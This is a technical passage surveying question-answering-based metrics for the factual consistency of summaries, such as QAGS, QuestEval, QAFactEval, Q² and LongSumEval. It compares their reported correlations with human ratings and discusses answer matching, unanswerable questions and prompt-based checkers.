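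Inherited errors are still possible. Given the question "When did the FDA reject the Ebola vaccine?", the model will probably choose 2019 from both texts, and none of the four options is that there was no rejection. MQAG filters out bad questions using only the probabilities from the summary. It calculates the effective number of options, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread). This number is 1 if the model is certain and 4 if all four options are equally likely. In the worked example it is about 1.5. Manakul and colleagues dropped questions above 2, which left 30 to 36 of every 50. Like the round-trip filter, this removes questions that can't be answered from the summary, but it keeps those for which the summary gives a wrong answer.

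They tested two versions, which differ in the data used to train the question writer. SQuAD's answers all appear word for word in the passage. RACE, a set of English exams from China, has answers that are often reworded. These are the Pearson correlations with human scores on 235 CNN/DailyMail and 239 XSum summaries from Wang and colleagues and 2,500 XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues:

| | CNN/DailyMail (235) | XSum (239) | XSum (2,500) |
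|---|---|---|---|
| MQAG, trained on SQuAD | 0.519 | 0.407 | 0.324 |
| MQAG, trained on RACE | 0.502 | 0.313 | 0.306 |
| QAGS | 0.437 | 0.200 | 0.101 |
| FEQA | 0.322 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| QuestEval | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.421 |
| BERTScore | 0.584 | 0.008 | 0.185 |
| Entailment model | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.362 |

MQAG's lead over the older metrics is clearest on the smaller XSum set. On CNN/DailyMail, it beat this rerun of QAGS but not the 0.545 that Wang and colleagues originally reported. On the largest set, QuestEval and a plain entailment model both did better than MQAG. The RACE version, whose questions should range more widely, never beat the SQuAD version on these three sets. Manakul and colleagues didn't separate the results by type of error, so MQAG's ability to catch wrong verbs is plausible from its design but hasn't been tested directly.

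Having GPT-3 write MQAG's questions and options without training lowered the correlations to 0.392 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.130 on the smaller XSum set. That result is for a model from 2022. MQAG is also slow on older hardware, taking about three seconds per question, or two and a half minutes for 50.

### Questions written from the source

Source-side questions are generated from the source alone, so they can't inherit an error from the summary. The model then looks for their answers in the summary. Scialom and colleagues used this approach in SummaQA, their 2019 fill-in-the-blank metric. They scored answers both by F1 and by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The probability score had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of relevance, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE, but they didn't test it against ratings of consistency.

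Two years later, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, combined both directions in one metric. The summary-side half, called precision, averages F1 scores much as QAGS does. The source-side half, called recall, is

recall = sum of [W × (1 − U)] / sum of W

Both sums run over the questions written from the source. U is the probability, according to the QA model, that the summary contains no answer, and W is the weight of the question. A separate model sets the weights. Scialom and colleagues trained it on human-written summaries to predict which questions a good summary would answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two halves:

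QuestEval score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall gives credit if the summary contains any answer, right or wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose to accept this because F1 gives no credit when the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics" and the summary has "ACL".

Suppose a summary gives 2014 as the year the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine, but the source gives 2019. The question "When did the FDA approve the Ebola vaccine?" might have a weight of 0.9 and a 5% chance of being unanswerable. A less important question about the earlier outbreak might have a weight of 0.3 and a 90% chance of being unanswerable. Recall is then (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) / 1.2 = 0.74. It would be the same if the summary had the right year, so only the precision half can detect the mistake.

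Questions generated from the source are a little better at catching a wrong verb. "What did the FDA approve in 2019?" has no answer in a summary that reports a rejection, so a strict model will lower the score. Invented material still lowers the score little, if at all, as with the earlier coverage metrics. An accurate one-sentence summary will fail most questions from a long article just because it's short.

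Researchers disagree about how well source-side questions measure consistency. Gabriel and colleagues compared SummaQA with FEQA and concluded that asking from the source is "most robust across domains". On real summaries, SummaQA's F1 score correlated with the level of error at −0.12 and −0.14, slightly better than FEQA's near-zero correlations. Fabbri and colleagues disagreed and left source-side questions out of QAFactEval. They argued that using such questions may confuse consistency with relevance, since a summary loses points for omitting something as well as for getting it wrong.

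The comparison by Gabriel and colleagues can't settle this. A correlation of −0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation, and SummaQA and FEQA differ in more than the direction of their questions. For example, SummaQA fills gaps, while FEQA generates full questions. SummaQA is also biased towards entities. On XSum, planting up to three entity errors cut its F1 score by 30%, while other errors cut it by 8%.

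Tests that change only the direction support Fabbri and colleagues. Scialom and colleagues measured each half of QuestEval separately. On SummEval, a set of labelled CNN/DailyMail summaries, the Pearson correlations with human ratings (multiplied by 100) were:

| | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Summary-side half only | 46.5 | 22.2 |
| Source-side half only | 30.5 | 37.6 |
| Both halves, learned weights | 42.0 | 39.2 |

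Adding source-side questions made QuestEval better at measuring relevance and worse at measuring consistency. On the smaller XSum set, its correlation with consistency was 32.7 with only summary-side questions, 13.9 with only source-side questions and 29.0 with both. QuestEval is still used as a general measure of quality, and *QFS-Composer* (2026) applies it alongside QAGS to summaries in less-resourced languages.

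Manakul and colleagues found the same pattern when MQAG generated its questions from the source. With the SQuAD version and no filter, the correlation fell from 0.508 to 0.272 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.396 to 0.017 on the smaller XSum set. Questions generated from the summary did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was on a set of podcast summaries, whose raters judged coverage and fluency as well as consistency.

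Questions written from the source suit translation better than summarization. A translation should keep everything in the original, so a missing answer points to an error, whereas a summary has to leave most of its source out. *AskQE* (2025) uses these questions to check machine translations. In one version, GPT-4o labels the roles in the source sentence, including time, place, manner and purpose, before a model writes the questions.

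## Answering from the source and comparing the answers

For each question, a check has to determine whether the source answers it and, if so, whether that answer means the same as the expected one.

### Why the QA model must be able to give no answer

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) tested its check for dialogue systems on short passages. According to one passage, Madonna grew up in Michigan and moved to New York City in 1978. Suppose a summary claims that she was born in 1978. The passage gives no date of birth, so the right response to "When was Madonna born?" is "unanswerable". A QA model that has to give an answer will probably pick 1978, the only year in the passage. If it does, its answer matches the summary, and the false claim gets a perfect score.

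Fabbri and colleagues point out that forced answers are especially likely to hide intrinsic errors, because the wrong phrase appears elsewhere in the source in a different context. Invented details are easier to catch. For example, one dialogue system gave Madonna's year of birth as 1968, which no answer copied from the passage could match.

QAFactEval uses the QA model that Deutsch and colleagues had used to measure coverage. It weighs its best answer against giving no answer, and outputs whichever is more probable. If it gives no answer, the question scores 0, a rule that Fabbri and colleagues call the answerability penalty. To test the rule, they switched it off and compared the model's most probable answer instead, with and without the round-trip filter:

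| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalty and filter | 77.5% |
| Penalty only | 73.8% |
| Filter only | 72.1% |
| Neither | 67.4% |

Removing the penalty lowers performance by 5.4 points, more than removing the filter does. Removing both lowers it by 10.1 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate drops, so the penalty and the filter seem to prevent different mistakes.

QA models learn from examples when to give no answer. SQuAD's second version has about 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote to look answerable (*Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, 2025). Scialom and colleagues made extra unanswerable examples for QuestEval by pairing questions with random paragraphs. With all questions weighted equally, this raised QuestEval's correlation with human ratings of consistency (multiplied by 100) from 42.5 to 43.7 on SummEval and from 28.5 to 30.4 on the smaller XSum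 set. The gains may be small because a random paragraph rarely contains anything that resembles an answer, while an article on the question's subject usually does.

### False alarms

A strict QA model can also reject questions that the source does answer. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, an article about the rock band Twisted Sister includes the words "The band will also perform two shows". The summary has nearly the same wording, "The band will perform two shows", but the model found no answer in the article to "Who will perform two shows?", so the question scored 0. When forced to answer, the model gave "Twisted Sister", which scored 0.80 against "the band". Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too general or the article too noisy.

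Honovich and colleagues' results give an idea of how often this happens. Their QA model found no answer to 55% of the questions about one dialogue system's inconsistent responses and 62% of those about another's. For consistent responses, the rates were 15% and 10%. Inconsistent responses made up half of these samples and produced 81% of the unanswerable questions. If only one response in ten were inconsistent, about two thirds of the unanswerable questions would come from consistent responses and be false alarms. The rates for full articles could be higher, because these responses had to match only a short passage.

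Large language models still have trouble with unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often fail to decline such questions. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), these models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but often answer unsolvable ones anyway. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reviews several benchmarks and reports the same tendency to answer confidently without enough evidence.

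Some models instead call answerable questions unanswerable. In *PeerQA* (2025), a small Llama 3 model did this for 55% of 383 answerable questions, even though it was given the relevant evidence from scientific papers. Anyone building a check therefore needs to test the chosen model on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Ways to compare two answers

F1 gives "Donald Trump" only half credit against "the President of the United States Donald Trump". The usual version first drops "a", "an" and "the", which leaves two words in one answer and six in the other. The answers share two words, so the score is (2 × 2) / (2 + 6) = 0.5. Exact match gives this pair 0.

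Some equivalent answers share no words at all. Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, compared exact match and F1 with two methods that can recognize paraphrases. One is BERTScore. The other, LERC, is a model trained to imitate human ratings of answers. F1 gives 0 to all these pairs:

| Expected answer | Answer found | BERTScore | LERC |
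|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Union | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| the child | toddler | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| emergency responders | paramedics | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Luis Enrique's side | Barcelona | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| six-time Olympic gold medalist | Usain Bolt | 0.34 | 0.35 |

LERC does best when one answer is a simple rewording of the other. It gives low scores to the last two pairs, which require knowing who coached the team and who won the medals.

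*MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) presents LERC, a model built from BERT that scores an answer by comparing it with the correct one. Crowd workers made the same comparison for 40,000 answers, rating each from 1 to 5. LERC predicts this rating from the passage, the question and both answers. On question collections left out of its training, its predictions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the workers' ratings, compared with 0.62 for the best word-overlap measure and 0.45 for BERTScore.

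LERC makes little use of the passage, though. A version that received only the two answers had a correlation of 0.742 on the validation data, almost as high as the full model's 0.755. LERC can also give high scores to answers that are related but not equivalent. When the correct answer to a question about someone's character was "mean", it scored "kind" 4.32 out of 5.

Q² compares answers with an entailment model instead. It scores each question as follows:

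1. If the two answers are identical, the score is 1. If the QA model found no answer, it is 0.
2. Otherwise, the question plus the source's answer becomes the premise, and the question plus the summary's answer becomes the hypothesis.
3. If the premise supports the hypothesis, the score is 1. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the score is 0.
4. If the entailment model finds neither, the score is the F1 of the two answers.

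For example, the premise might be "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" and the hypothesis "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? LA". Including the question gives the model context for two very short answers.

Unlike F1, this comparison depends on which answer comes from the source, so it suits a consistency check. If the source's answer is "the President of the United States Donald Trump" and the summary's is "Donald Trump", the source's answer supports the summary's. If the answers are swapped, the summary adds a title that the source never gives, and the source's answer no longer supports the summary's, but F1 is 0.5 in both cases.

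Honovich and colleagues labelled any response that scored 0.5 or less as inconsistent. With entailment, Q² labelled 77.3% of responses correctly, compared with 73.1% with F1 alone. Entailment raised the share of consistent responses labelled correctly from 55% to 68%, but lowered the share of inconsistent ones labelled correctly from 91% to 87%. F1 gives lower scores overall, so a lower threshold might have reduced the difference in accuracy. But entailment also widened the gap between the average scores of consistent and inconsistent responses, from 0.36 to 0.46 for one dialogue system and from 0.54 to 0.62 for the other.

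### Whether a better comparison improves the check

Deutsch and Roth tested the comparison step separately from the rest of the check. One of them labelled 600 pairs of answers as having the same meaning or not, including 200 pairs from FEQA. They then put each method into FEQA and measured the correlation of its scores with human ratings of consistency on SummEval. The table sets their results beside those for QAFactEval:

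| | QAFactEval: balanced accuracy | FEQA: accuracy on answer pairs | FEQA: correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4% | 76.0% | 0.17 |
| F1 | 71.7% | 91.0% | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | Not tested | 82.5% | 0.15 |
| Original LERC | 71.8% | 88.5% | 0.18 |
| LERC built on a larger model | 77.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

F1 did well on the FEQA pairs because the summarizers copied heavily from their articles, so the two answers usually shared words. But on 200 pairs from Deutsch and colleagues' coverage metric, which compares machine summaries with human-written ones, F1 was right only 79.5% of the time, barely better than always giving the more common label (78.5%). LERC was right 88.0% of the time.

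Switching FEQA's answer comparison from exact match to F1 raised accuracy on the answer pairs by 15 points, but FEQA's correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. Its other steps evidently introduced too much error for a better comparison to make much difference.

QAFactEval benefited only from a stronger version of LERC. The original LERC gave almost the same result as F1, consistent with Deutsch and Roth's finding. Most of the improvement came from rebuilding LERC on a model about three times as large, which raised accuracy to 77.3%. A change to that model's earlier training added the last 0.2 points.

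Fabbri and colleagues also tried skipping the comparison, scoring each question 1 if it could be answered from the source and 0 if not. This method reached 73.3%, slightly better than F1. QAFactEval's long questions repeat most of the summary sentence, so if one can be answered from the source, the claim is usually correct. The best version of LERC still added four points by detecting some cases where the source's answer differs from the summary's.

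QuestEval initially used only F1 for its summary-side questions, because Scialom and colleagues wanted to be sure the two answers meant the same thing. Kamoi and colleagues describe a version that averages F1, BERTScore and the estimated probability that the source answers the question. A wrong answer can then get a fair amount of credit just because the source has some answer. If F1 is 0, BERTScore is 0.3 and the probability is 0.9, the question scores 0.4, whereas QAFactEval would score only how well the answers match.

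A newer option is to have a large language model judge whether two answers match. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, collected human verdicts on 1,288 answers that language models gave to reading-comprehension questions. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with these verdicts, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the judge didn't see the passage, perhaps because comparing two short answers is simple enough that the extra context didn't help.

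The comparison put F1 at a disadvantage because the models often answered in full sentences. One wrote "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" where the expected answer was "2". This is much less of a problem when the QA model copies short phrases from the source.

Other studies suggest that language models are good at this narrow task. In *EnronQA* (2025), a human checker disagreed with the model's verdict on only four of 200 answer pairs. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a language model as the judge partly because F1 gives the pair "The early Polish state" and "Poland" a score of 0. A small judge's accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average from that of a model nearly 60 times its size. None of these studies scored summaries, and the FEQA results suggest that accurate comparison alone may not make the whole check more accurate.

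### Why stronger QA models hardly helped

Fabbri and colleagues tried five QA models in QAFactEval, including some that write their own answers instead of copying them from the source. Balanced accuracy ranged only from 75.7% to 77.5%, and a model a third the size of the best one scored half a point lower. They concluded that QA ability wasn't what limited the metric's performance.

That conclusion is too broad, because the same large model decided which questions were answerable in every run. Fabbri and colleagues kept it fixed because some of the other models hadn't learned to leave a question unanswered. The alternatives only had to answer questions that the large model had already marked as answerable. The experiment therefore shows that even a modest model can usually find the right phrase once another model has established that there is one. Recognizing when there isn't one is also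 part of QA ability, and the answerability penalty alone accounted for 5.4 points.

In QAGS, the QA model answered questions from both the source and the summary, yet Wang and colleagues found no benefit from versions of BERT with higher SQuAD scores. But they had fewer than 240 summaries from each dataset, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Honovich and colleagues replaced the QA model in Q² with a smaller one. The correlation with human judgements across simulated dialogue systems stayed at 0.98, which is too close to the maximum to be very informative. The average scores suggest that the smaller model separates consistent from inconsistent responses slightly less well. The gap between them shrank from 0.46 to 0.42 for one system and from 0.62 to 0.60 for the other, mainly because inconsistent responses scored higher.

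Deutsch and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about measuring coverage. They manually annotated about 2,900 question-answer pairs and identified the QA model and the comparison of answers as the bottlenecks. They estimated that with human-level performance on both, their metric would beat every other automatic metric at scoring individual summaries.

These findings are compatible if the models in the experiments were all too weak for the differences between them to matter. In Wang and colleagues' audit, about a third of the answers from the article were wrong, which supports this explanation. Using a model with a somewhat better SQuAD score did little to fix that, but a model that rarely got these answers wrong might help a great deal.

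### Several valid answers

When the source has several correct answers, as with the question about heavy rain, one solution is to collect them all and compare them as lists. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, pairs up the items in two lists and uses a language model to judge each pair. It then combines the share of given items that are correct with the share of expected items that are present. In one example, both given items are correct but two others are missing, so the score is 0.67. A consistency check should use only the first share, because a summary may leave things out. For example, a summary that correctly names two of four flooded towns should score 1.

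Direction also matters when a language model judges the answers. In Ho and colleagues' data, the correct answer to a question about two people's shared profession was "actor". The model accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", but the human annotator rejected it. In a summary, the four extra professions would be unsupported claims.

The judge also accepted "hip hop artist" where the full answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". The annotator rejected this too, but a consistency check should accept it, because the summary would only be leaving something out. The prompt for a judge therefore needs to specify that omissions are acceptable and additions are not. The judge did worst on questions about jobs, where its verdicts had a correlation of 0.35 with human verdicts on 72 answers, compared with 0.90 for numbers.

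### Numbers and dates

Word overlap works poorly for numbers. "27 April" and "30 April" share one of their two words, so they get an F1 score of 0.5 even though they are different dates. Exact match correctly treats them as different, but it also treats "38" and "38 years" as different.

A more serious weakness is that LERC can give a wrong number a perfect score. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the correct age is 18, but LERC gives the answer 19 a perfect 5. This may be partly due to its training data. One of the question collections used to train it has many numerical answers, but Chen and colleagues left out the pairs in which both answers were numbers, because a number that differs from the correct one is always wrong. LERC therefore had fewer examples from which to learn that rule. Converting both answers to numbers and comparing their values would avoid the problem, though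 the check would still need to allow for rounding.

Even when the comparison catches a wrong number, averaging the scores across answers can hide it. In an example from *TRUE*, a summary says the US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 87, but the source gives her age as 92. If the other answers match, the average stays high. *TRUE* found that averaging led Q² to miss subtle errors, and suggests using the lowest score instead.

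Using the lowest question score as the summary's overall score would catch more errors but raise many more false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly fails 10% of questions about true claims, and these failures are independent. With ten questions, an entirely accurate summary would then have a 65% chance of at least one failure. Using the lowest score makes sense only if mistakes in answering and comparison are very rare.

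### Evidence in distant passages

Long sources make the right answer harder to find. *TRUE* pooled examples from ten datasets and grouped them by the length of the source. The three best checks, including Q², did worse when the source was longer than 200 words. Length may not be the only cause, because many of the short texts come from fact-checking and paraphrasing tasks and the long ones from news. On sources of more than 500 words, Q² still had at least an 82.5% chance of scoring a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one.

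Sometimes no single passage contains the answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) gives the example of how many Indian states have an international border, which a reader may have to work out from several paragraphs. Similarly, if a news article reports two deaths near the top and a third near the end, a summary can correctly give a total of three even though the article never states it. An extractive QA model can only copy its answer from the article, so it will probably answer "two", and the check will mark a true claim as false.

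Models that write their own answers can combine such details. One of Ho and colleagues' questions asks when the 1916 takeover of Enniscorthy, a town in Ireland, ended. According to the passage, it began on Thursday, 27 April, and lasted until Sunday. A language model combined these details to answer "30 April". An extractive model could have copied "Sunday", which is also correct but has an F1 of 0 against "30 April".

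## Using one large language model for every step

QAFactEval needs a parser to pick the answer spans, one trained model to write questions, another to answer them and a third to compare the answers. A general-purpose language model can do all four jobs from written instructions, without further training. Users can easily change what the questions cover by editing the prompt, for example to ask about verbs or causes.

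### Building the check from prompts

A version built in 2026 could go through these steps:

1. Give the model only the summary. Ask it to list the claims, then write at least one question per claim with a short expected answer. Ask specifically for questions about numbers, main verbs, negations, causes and words such as "may".
2. Give the model the summary and the questions, without the expected answers. Rewrite any question that gets a different answer from the expected one.
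3. Give the model the source and the questions, again without the expected answers.
4. Give the model each question with its two answers. Ask whether the source's answer supports the summary's, allowing omissions but not additions.
5. List every mismatch beside the passage it came from, and keep "the source disagrees" apart from "the source doesn't mention it".

The prompt for step 3 might read: "Answer each question using only the article below. If the article doesn't contain the answer, write 'not stated'. Otherwise, give a short answer and copy the sentence that supports it." A simple program can then check whether the copied sentence appears in the article.

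For the summary that falsely says the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine, step 1 could produce the question "What did the FDA decide about the Ebola vaccine?" and the expected answer "to reject it". In step 3, the model should answer "to approve it". Unlike MQAG, a model that writes its own answers doesn't need four ready-made options to ask this question.

Each step is a separate call, so the model receives only the text it needs. If the expected answer were included when the model answers from the source, the model might repeat it. Including the source when the model writes the questions might limit them to claims that the source supports.

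Nguyen and colleagues recommend five to seven questions per summary, but any fixed number will leave claims untested in a long summary. Gilhuly and Shahzad argue that it is easier to get a model to list nearly all the facts in a summary than to write questions that cover them all, which is the reason for starting with a list of claims.

The final report should show the worst answers as well as the average score. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) had language models score each point of a dialogue summary without using questions. The average of these scores agreed best with human judgement, and the lowest score came second, probably because the models tended to overrate faithfulness.

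### Yes/no questions about BBC articles

Gilhuly and Shahzad prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to check summaries of 6,370 BBC articles of 100 to 400 words each. The summaries came from seven systems. The simplest, TextRank, copies an article's two most central sentences, and the others ranged from small trained summarizers to GPT-3.5-Turbo itself.

It wrote three or four yes/no questions from each summary, at least one of which was supposed to have the answer "no", and recorded the correct answers in a key. In separate calls, it then answered the questions from the article and from the summary, with "unknown" as a third option. Gilhuly and Shahzad classified the pairs of answers as follows:

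| Answer from article | Answer from summary | Classification | Counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The same | Consistent (strong) | Yes |
| Unknown | Unknown | Consistent (weak) | Yes |
| Yes or no | The opposite | Inconsistent | No |
| Unknown | Yes or no | Hallucination | No |
| Yes or no | Unknown | Non-informative | No |

The consistency score is the share of questions counted as matches. Two of the scoring rules are questionable. A question that neither text can answer raises the score, although it tests nothing. A question that only the article can answer lowers the score, although the question itself is faulty because it should have come from the summary. A round-trip filter would remove both kinds of question.

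Gilhuly and Shahzad also checked the evaluator itself. They measured how often GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers from the summary matched the key it had written from the same summary. A perfect evaluator would score 1. For comparison, they had the model list each summary's facts and judge whether each was consistent with the article. Some of the results were:

| Source of summary | Question check | Agreement with own key | Fact check |
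|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.879 |
| BART-large | 0.831 | 0.834 | 0.876 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.788 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.806 | 0.858 | 0.899 |
| The BBC's own summaries | 0.620 | 0.845 | 0.686 |

TextRank copies its summary sentences from the article, so nearly every question should match, but about one in five didn't. If these failures are independent, a copied summary has only a 41% chance of passing all four questions.

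The evaluator's answers also differed from its own answer key on 13% to 17% of questions, depending on the summarizer. Formatting accounts for some of these mismatches, because a summary got 0 on this measure if the key was in the wrong format or an answer was missing. But the evaluator's error is still several times larger than the 0.043 gap between the best and worst of the seven systems, so the study can't rank them. It can show that the BBC's own summaries are less consistent with the articles than the machine summaries. An earlier manual review of this dataset supports that result: it found that 37% of the English summaries contained information that wasn't in the article.

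Anyone building a prompted check can measure agreement with the key without human labels, but this measure probably overstates the evaluator's ability. A summary is much easier to answer from than an article because it is short and the questions use its wording. Gilhuly and Shahzad didn't collect human verdicts on the summaries, so the study doesn't show how many real errors the check caught. They expected a stronger evaluator than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from 2023, to agree with its key more often.

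### LongSumEval and its scores

*LongSumEval* produces two separate scores. For coverage, a language model writes 6 to 12 questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary:

coverage = (number of questions the summary can answer) / (number of questions)

As with QuestEval's recall, a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. For consistency, the model writes 4 to 10 questions and answers from the summary, then answers the same questions from the source. It may reply "UNANSWERABLE" in both parts. With N questions, the second score is

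consistency = (1/N) × [sum of the similarity scores above 0.6]

The similarity score compares the two answers to a question, usually by word overlap. If four questions have similarities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the 0.5 falls below the threshold and counts as 0, so the overall score is (1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.45. The paper's pseudocode appears to count every answer above the threshold as 1, which would give 0.5. The threshold removes the partial credit for matching "27 April" with "30 April", but also for matching "Donald Trump" with his name and full title.

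Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with two open models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. These are the Kendall's tau values for consistency, using word overlap:

| Dataset | 32-billion model | 8-billion model | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | 0.667 | 0.450 | 0.567 |
| CNN/DailyMail (235 summaries) | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.173 |
| XSum (239 summaries) | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.182 |
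| Scientific papers | 0.455 | 0.303 | 0.273 |
| Government reports | 0.121 | −0.061 | −0.182 |
| Reddit posts | 0.252 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Patents | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The larger model did better on every dataset, so the choice of model matters a good deal. The high figure for patents is weak evidence because it seems to be based on ranking no more than six summarizers and isn't statistically significant. The figure for government reports isn't statistically significant either.

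The CNN/DailyMail and XSum sets each contain summaries from a single system, so their figures measure how well the check ranks individual summaries. A tau of 0.191 means that, ignoring ties, the check and the human raters ordered about 60% of summary pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. On XSum, replacing QuestEval's trained models with a prompted 32-billion-parameter model made almost no difference.

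Comparing answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) did worse than word overlap on most datasets. On XSum, it reduced the larger model's tau to 0.002. This may be because embeddings often place two different dates or names close together.

### Revising a summary from its failed questions

A failed question also shows what to correct. If a summary has the wrong date, the check has already produced a question about the date and an answer from the source. Nguyen and colleagues give these to the model and ask it to correct the summary while changing as little as possible. If coverage is poor, they give it the questions that couldn't be answered from the summary. The model then scores the new version, and the cycle repeats until both scores are high enough or it reaches a set limit.

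The scores rose sharply for summaries that started with low consistency, which Nguyen and colleagues defined as below 0.73:

| Dataset | Low scorers before revision | Low scorers after revision | All summaries before revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.561 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Daily Mail | 0.566 | 0.766 | 0.785 |
| Scientific papers | 0.538 | 0.691 | 0.778 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.518 | 0.752 | 0.762 |
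| Patents | 0.582 | 0.858 | 0.820 |

These gains are hard to interpret because the same method that guided the revisions also scored them. The low-scoring summaries selected for revision also probably included some that were fine but scored badly because of a poor question or a misread article. Scoring those again would move them towards the average even without revision. On three of the five datasets, the revised summaries ended up very close to the average for all unrevised summaries, as they would if much of the gain came from this effect. Only the patent summaries clearly passed that average. A fairer test would also score the unrevised summaries a second time, or have people compare the two versions.

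Revision can also make summaries less consistent. When Nguyen and colleagues revised all the summaries of scientific papers, average coverage rose from 0.532 to 0.586, but consistency fell from 0.778 to 0.732. Adding missing content gives the model more chances to make mistakes. They advise revising only summaries that score below a threshold, and fixing consistency before coverage, although their own procedure fixes coverage first.

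The correction prompt is also risky because it presents the model's answer from the source as the truth. If the model has misread the source, it will replace a correct statement with a false one. Anyone using this method for something important should read the supporting passage before accepting a change.

### Explanations that the source lacks

Some summaries add information on purpose. A plain-language summary of a medical study might explain what a bronchodilator is, even though the study's abstract does not. A strict consistency check will mark the explanation as an error even if it is correct.

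*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) studied 200 plain-language summaries from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Annotators classified 44% of the sentences as explanations and the rest as simplifications of the abstract. About two thirds of the explanations had no matching sentence in the abstract.

PlainQAFact therefore starts by sorting the sentences with a small trained classifier. It answers questions about simplifications from the abstract alone. For explanations, it also retrieves passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The final score averages over the sentences:

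score = (S × number of simplifications + E × number of explanations) / (number of sentences)

S and E are the average scores for simplifications and explanations, respectively. If six simplifications average 0.8 and four explanations average 0.6, the summary scores 0.72. This score mixes consistency with the abstract and truth, because an explanation can pass without support from the abstract.

The method uses a large language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, only to pick the answer spans. Older trained models write and answer the questions. The method is closer to QAFactEval with a search engine than to a check done entirely by prompting.

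To test the metrics, You and Guo had GPT-4o make false versions of the summaries by changing a number, name or verb in each sentence or negating the sentence. They measured how often a random accurate summary scored above a random false one, where guessing gives 50%. For summaries made up only of explanations, retrieval raised this rate from 72.7% to 81.0%. For whole summaries, PlainQAFact reached 96.4%, the same as QAFactEval without retrieval. GPT-4o reached 99.2% by grading each summary directly against the abstract.

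These summaries were easy to tell apart because the false ones had an error in every sentence. On machine-written summaries with natural errors, PlainQAFact reached 66.1%, while QAFactEval reached 81.6% and GPT-4o 75.7%. The ranking is uncertain because that set had 33 false summaries and many doubtful labels, but there is no sign that retrieval helped.

Retrieval also causes mistakes. One summary correctly described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square. For the question "The patch is a small, thin, what kind of square applied to the ...", the search returned a passage about dressings for skin grafts. The model answered with a kind of gauze strip, so the true sentence got a low score. The classifier also makes mistakes, with 77% accuracy on test sentences.

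*ReLay* (2026) makes a similar distinction using only prompts, without questions. A model splits a plain-language summary into single facts and labels each as a simplification or an expansion of the abstract. Given a second prompt, a model then judges whether the abstract supports each simplification.

### Which faults shrink and which remain

Large language models write much better questions than the models trained for this task in 2020. In LongSumEval, three people checked 450 questions from the larger model and judged that 98% had an answer in the document. They also checked 390 answers. The model's substantive answers were factually consistent 99% of the time, but 12.5% of its refusals to answer were wrong because the document contained the information. QAGS got about a third of its answers wrong when answering from the article, though the two samples aren't directly comparable.

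Using a language model to compare the answers should also make missed paraphrases rarer. Neither LongSumEval nor PlainQAFact takes full advantage of this. PlainQAFact compares answers with BERTScore, which gave a true sentence a low score because the summary had "infection" where the source's answer was "SARS-CoV-2".

Choosing what to ask about remains a problem. The people who checked LongSumEval's questions thought only 60% of the question sets covered all the key points. You and Guo asked Llama for "the most important keywords", which tends to produce nouns. One faulty summary cut a range of figures short, ending in "0." The model picked "physicians" as the answer span, and the question about physicians got a matching answer. No question covered the figures. In a review of 324 sentences, You and Guo traced 16 of 109 errors to mishandled numbers.

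Including example questions in the prompt can make the generated questions worse. When Gilhuly and Shahzad did this, GPT-3.5-Turbo often copied the examples word for word, even for summaries on other subjects, so they replaced the examples with placeholders such as "your question here". A program can catch this copying by searching the output for the prompt's examples.

A language model may also answer from its training data instead of from the source. The BBC article about the London mayoral candidate never gave the year of the election, but the training data may show that it was 2016. If the model answers "2016" instead of "not stated", the unsupported year passes the check. Asking the model to quote the sentence that supports its answer helps, because the article has no such sentence.

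Using one model throughout makes shared mistakes more likely. Even the two separate models in QAGS treated "unbeaten" as "won", and a single model can repeat such a misreading at every step, including when it compares the answers. The model's agreement with its own answer key won't reveal the mistake. Using a different model for step 3 might, unless that model misreads the text in the same way.

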